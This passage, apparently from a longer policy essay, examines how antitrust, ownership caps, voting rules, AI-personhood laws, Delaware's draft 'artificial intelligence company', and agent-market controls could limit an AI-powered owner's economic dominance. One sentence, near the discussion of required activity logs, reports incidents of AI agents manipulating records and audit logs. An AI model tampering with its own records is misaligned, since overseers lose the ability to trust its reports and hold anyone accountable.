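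In 1945 an American appeals court came close to treating growth itself as an offence. It held that Alcoa, which made about 90% of the new aluminium sold in the United States, had unlawfully monopolised the market, partly by "doubling and redoubling its capacity before others entered the field". Davidson's company would do much the same with robots. Later decisions were more lenient. In 1980 the Federal Trade Commission dismissed a case against the chemical maker DuPont, which had expanded its production of a white pigment ahead of demand. The commission judged the expansion a reasonable response to DuPont's low costs and the growth it expected. The government also did more than the court to create competitors for Alcoa, by selling them aluminium plants it had built during the Second World War.

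The antitrust case against Google's search engine shows how slowly such cases can move and how they can come to involve AI. The Justice Department sued in October 2020. In August 2024 a judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, mainly by paying Apple and other companies to make it the default search engine. When he decided on remedies in September 2025, he had to consider chatbots that hadn't existed when the case began. He barred Google from exclusive contracts for its search engine and its Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser.

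The case took almost five years to get from complaint to remedy. A company whose physical capital doubled every year would grow about 30-fold in that time. Authorities can act faster when they can impose temporary orders. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Meta was abusing its position by keeping other companies' AI assistants off WhatsApp. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the policy the same month, before finishing its own investigation. Such an order can reopen a market, but the dominant company still owns all its factories.

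### A cap on purchases that leaves growth alone

American law already limits how large a bank can become by buying other banks. Under the Riegle-Neal Act of 1994, regulators may not approve a bank's purchase of a bank in another state if the buyer would then hold more than 10% of all deposits at insured American banks. The cap does not limit growth from attracting customers. If a bank starts with 8% of deposits, and its deposits grow by 7% a year while everyone else's grow by 4%, it passes 10% after about nine years without buying anything.

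JPMorgan Chase was able to buy First Republic Bank when it failed in May 2023, despite already holding more than 10% of US deposits, because the cap that normally blocks such purchases has an exception for failing banks. Merger law similarly lets companies argue that a purchase does no harm if the business would otherwise close. Both exceptions could help an AI company. If its robots brought a steelworks close to failure, the company might be the only buyer with enough money to save it.

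Suppose a government copied the banking rule and barred any purchase that would give a company more than 10% of the country's generating capacity. An AI company with 9% could not buy a competitor with 2%, but it could build the same amount. Building would still be better for the country than a purchase, because it would add new power stations and the company would have to wait for turbines and grid connections, which matters if its lead in AI is brief.

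Ownership limits can also cover what a company builds, if building requires a permit. In 2004 Congress limited each company's television stations to a combined reach of 39% of American households. A broadcaster can't get round this by putting up new transmitters, because every station needs a licence. Governments could attach similar limits to permits for power stations, mines and large data centres. Limiting robots this way would be much harder, because companies can usually install machines in their factories without a permit.

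### Rules about who may own what

In the United States, a committee of officials reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and of some land near sensitive sites, and the president can block a deal on national security grounds. The committee generally has no power over a foreign company that builds a new factory. These rules would not apply to an American owner at home, but other governments could use theirs against her. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI company might respond to a stubborn supplier like ASML with a hostile takeover. The Netherlands screens investments in sensitive technology and could block it. Screening would not protect a steelworks that already depended on the company's rented machines, because there would be no purchase to review.

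A government can also approve a purchase but keep some control over the company. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the American government received a "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. This share limits what the owner can do with the steelworks but gives the public none of the profits, whereas many public stakes in AI companies would give people money and leave the founder in charge. If a government held a golden share in a company that supplied most of the country's electricity, it could forbid the company to cut anyone off.

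An owner can comply with restrictions on farmland ownership and still collect rent from the land. North Dakota has restricted corporate ownership of farmland since 1932. In 2022 a trust connected to Bill Gates bought about 2,100 acres there, and the state's attorney general accepted the purchase because the trust would lease the land to farmers. Gates is the largest private owner of American farmland, but his roughly 270,000 acres are only about 0.03% of the total. No single owner is close to dominating American farmland, with or without such laws.

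### Votes without ownership

Limits on how many shares a person may hold can miss the people who have the most control. If a founder's shares carry n votes each and everyone else's carry one, she has a majority when her fraction of the company exceeds

f = 1/(n + 1).

If an owner's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, she needs about 9.1% of the company's shares to hold a majority of the votes. With twenty votes per share, she needs less than 5%. A rule that nobody may own more than 10% of a large company would leave her in control in either case.

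These shares also affect how much a founder can buy with the company's stock. Suppose she owns 15% of the company in shares that carry ten votes each, while all other shares carry one. She then has about 64% of the votes. If the company doubles its number of shares to pay for power stations and each new share carries one vote, she falls to 45% and loses her majority. If the new shares carry no votes, she keeps her 64%.

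Legislators could require one vote per share, or make founders' extra votes expire. Some large investors want founders' special shares to turn into ordinary ones seven years after a company goes public. Founders reply that their extra votes protect long-term projects from impatient shareholders. Taking those votes away wouldn't necessarily give the public control. In a company with millions of small shareholders, the managers often decide. If an AI system makes the managers' decisions, those shareholders may find the system harder to stop than a founder would.

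### Whether an AI system may own or run a company

Some lawyers believe that an AI system can already run a company with no human in charge. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) repeats Nay's 2023 claim in the journal *Science* that nothing in the law of several American states clearly prevents this. Delaware requires the directors of a corporation to be human, but a limited liability company (LLC) needs no directors. The law professor Shawn Bayern has described how a person could form an LLC, sign an agreement that the company will do whatever a program decides, and then withdraw as its owner. In many states an LLC that stays without an owner must eventually dissolve, so Bayern also considered having two such companies own each other. A court might reject these lawyers' readings of the statutes.

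Idaho, Utah and North Dakota have passed measures against recognising AI as a legal person, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Tennessee's governor signed a similar law in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026).

Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further by prohibiting AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). A committee held three hearings on the bill, the last on 13 November 2025 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*), but had not sent it to the full House by April 2026. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the legislative session ends in December. A Missouri bill that would similarly ban AI systems from owning property or serving as a manager or director had a Senate committee hearing in March 2026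 (KBIA, *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations*, 2026). The Missouri bill would also make an AI system's owner or user responsible for any harm it caused.

Hoel and Aguirre argue in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that legal personhood for advanced AI would be disastrous. They recommend registration, decisions that people can read, and keeping natural persons in control.

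Such laws would mainly stop AI systems from holding assets in their own name. They would do little about an owner who uses AI to run companies she legally owns, or about the fund whose human directors approve everything its AI proposes, which would still have human directors. The main benefit would be that a court could always find a person to hold responsible.

### Companies that an AI may legally manage

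Delaware, where more than two thirds of the Fortune 500 have their legal home, is considering the opposite approach. A draft law, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, with an AI agent as its manager. Each AIC would have exactly one owner, a person or an ordinary Delaware company, and could pursue any lawful business except banking. At first, AICs would exist only in a 30-month trial. A committee of officials, lawyers and AI specialists would admit applicants, who would have to swear that they could shut their agents down. As of 19 November 2026, nobody had yet introduced the bill, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Legislators return in January 2027.

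Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that autonomous commerce is coming anyway, and that giving it a legal form gives people someone to sue. Both have an interest in the plan, Patibanda-Sanchez as Delaware's Secretary of State and Nay as head of Norm Ai, the company that leads the public-private partnership behind it. The state also has a financial motive. According to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), company fees and taxes bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of Delaware's revenue, and Texas and Nevada have been drawing companies away.

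The draft bars an AIC from owning another AIC, so AI-run firms could not form the kind of closed loop that Scott Alexander imagined by directly owning one another. But an ordinary LLC can own an AIC, so the rule's wording might allow one AIC to own an LLC that owned a second AIC, unless the committee refused to admit them. The draft also requires each company to hold a minimum amount of cash or similar assets. This requirement protects people the company harms but does not cap what the company may own.

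Even that protection may be weak. Claudio Zucca argues, in a paper described in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), that minimum capital requirements stop being effective when an owner can create AI entities at almost no cost. Suppose a business holds $100 million and a customer wins $20 million in damages. A single company could pay in full. If the owner had divided the business into 100 companies with $1 million each, the customer could collect only $1 million from the one responsible. Zucca adds that many entities would run on the same model, so one defect could cause harm across all of them at once.

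The same trick would defeat an ownership cap that applied to each company separately. An owner limited to 10% of a country's power stations could form ten companies that each own 5%. Competition authorities already deal with this by treating companies under common control as one. To do the same for AI-run firms, officials would need a reliable record of who controls each one.

Critics doubt that anyone would be accountable. Christopher Bruner, a law professor quoted in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, said there was "no overarching regulatory plan" for the fallout. Patibanda-Sanchez responds that the aim is to define who is liable, and the draft would let courts presume that an AI agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions. Fasken notes that people also behave well because they have a conscience and fear losing their job or going to prison, none of which applies to software. Each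 AIC would have to keep a log of its activities, but Fasken points to recent incidents in which AI agents manipulated records and audit logs. The public might not learn of such problems because, Quinn reports, the draft would exempt many of the records from Delaware's freedom of information law.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised "non-human corporations" in June 2026, but his government's bill would still require a human administrator to oversee each company's operations, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. The bill, which the government sent to the Senate, covers companies that operate without employees. elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria* reports that such a company would pay for damage from its own assets. Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores* reports that the bill was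 in committee in September.

### Controls on agent markets

Company law deals with firms one at a time, but in an agent market thousands of AI agents might trade for the same owner. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that some markets may need strict protocols for agents' credentials, registration and monitoring. Registration has to come before any limit on what one owner may hold, because she could otherwise evade the limit by dividing her balance among agents that nobody can trace to her.

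Officials could then supervise the exchange of agent currency for ordinary money, which would make the market less permeable. Take the owner whose agents earn $110 billion a year, or about $300 million a day. If exchanging more than $10 million a day required human approval, she would need it every day. She could avoid this if she were able to spread the money over 100 unconnected accounts, with about $3 million a day exchanged through each. Banks face the same problem with customers who split up cash deposits to avoid reporting rules, which is a crime in the United States.

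Position limits cap how much of a market one trader can hold. In 1979 the Hunt brothers, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, bought enormous quantities of silver and silver futures with their partners, and the price rose from about $6 an ounce to nearly $50 in January 1980. The exchanges then capped the number of contracts a trader could hold, and one temporarily allowed traders only to reduce their positions. By the end of March the price was below $11. The exchanges were able to stop rich buyers from cornering a physical commodity because the Hunts depended on borrowed money and on markets whose rules the exchanges could change. An owner who had stored silver and paid for it in full would have lost money but kept the silver.

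Trading halts give people time to react. Tomašev and colleagues use the flash crash of 2010 as a "cautionary tale" because AI agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people have to set up the safeguards in advance. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell about 9%, mostly within minutes, and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Regulators traced the start of the crash to one fund's automated sale of $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, the effect of which other automated traders amplified. The futures stopped falling after the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds.

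Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Cancelling trades is easy when both sides hold only electronic claims. If an agent had exchanged its gains for dollars and bought a power station, officials would have had to take the station from its owner or compensate the seller some other way. Checks at the point of exchange could therefore be more useful than trying to reverse trades afterwards.

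Trading halts and position limits are designed to prevent crashes and cornered markets. They would not stop an owner whose agents made slightly better bargains every day for twenty years, because she might never hold a large position in any one market or cause a sudden fall in prices.

### What the audit rules of 2026 cover

The new duties on AI developers concern safety. Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, applies to developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), they must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report dangerous incidents within 72 hours and undergo an independent audit every year. These are risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so a developer could pass every audit while buying or building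 a tenth of the country's power stations.

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't fill this gap either. The Associated Press reported that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are ways for the companies to supervise their own work, and none of them limits how much the companies may own.

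Auditors could still provide an early warning, because they may see things that competition authorities don't. An auditor who examines a developer's unreleased models could learn that it is years ahead of its rivals. If the audit also covered how much computing power the company kept for itself and what its robots were building, a government might hear of an industrial build-up before the first factory was finished. Legislators would have to add these subjects to the audits and let auditors share their findings with officials who have the power to act.

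### Borders and incumbents

An owner can choose her companies' legal home more easily than the location of her power stations. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez warn that AI-run business will move offshore if the United States offers it no legal form, and Fasken thinks other jurisdictions might copy Delaware to earn the fees. But a government can apply its rules to any company that does business on its territory. In 2001 the European Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, another American company, after American officials had approved it. It could do this because both companies needed European customers. The EU would have less influence over an owner who built robot factories in a country with few rules and used most of their output to build more factories there.

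Rules can also protect companies that are already large. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, has asked Delaware for documents about its plan. He fears that hidden interests could use the state's AI rules to lock out competitors, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*. Compliance costs can lock out competitors even if nobody intends it. Audits and paperwork costing $20 million a year would take 4% of revenue at a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, but about 0.02% at Anthropic, based on its October 2026 revenue rate.

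Caps on purchases have a similar weakness. Two banks that each hold 6% of American deposits can't merge across state lines to challenge JPMorgan, because together they would exceed the 10% cap, while JPMorgan keeps the larger share it already has. If an AI company had gained 30% of a country's electricity supply by building power plants, the same kind of cap would prevent its smaller competitors from combining against it.
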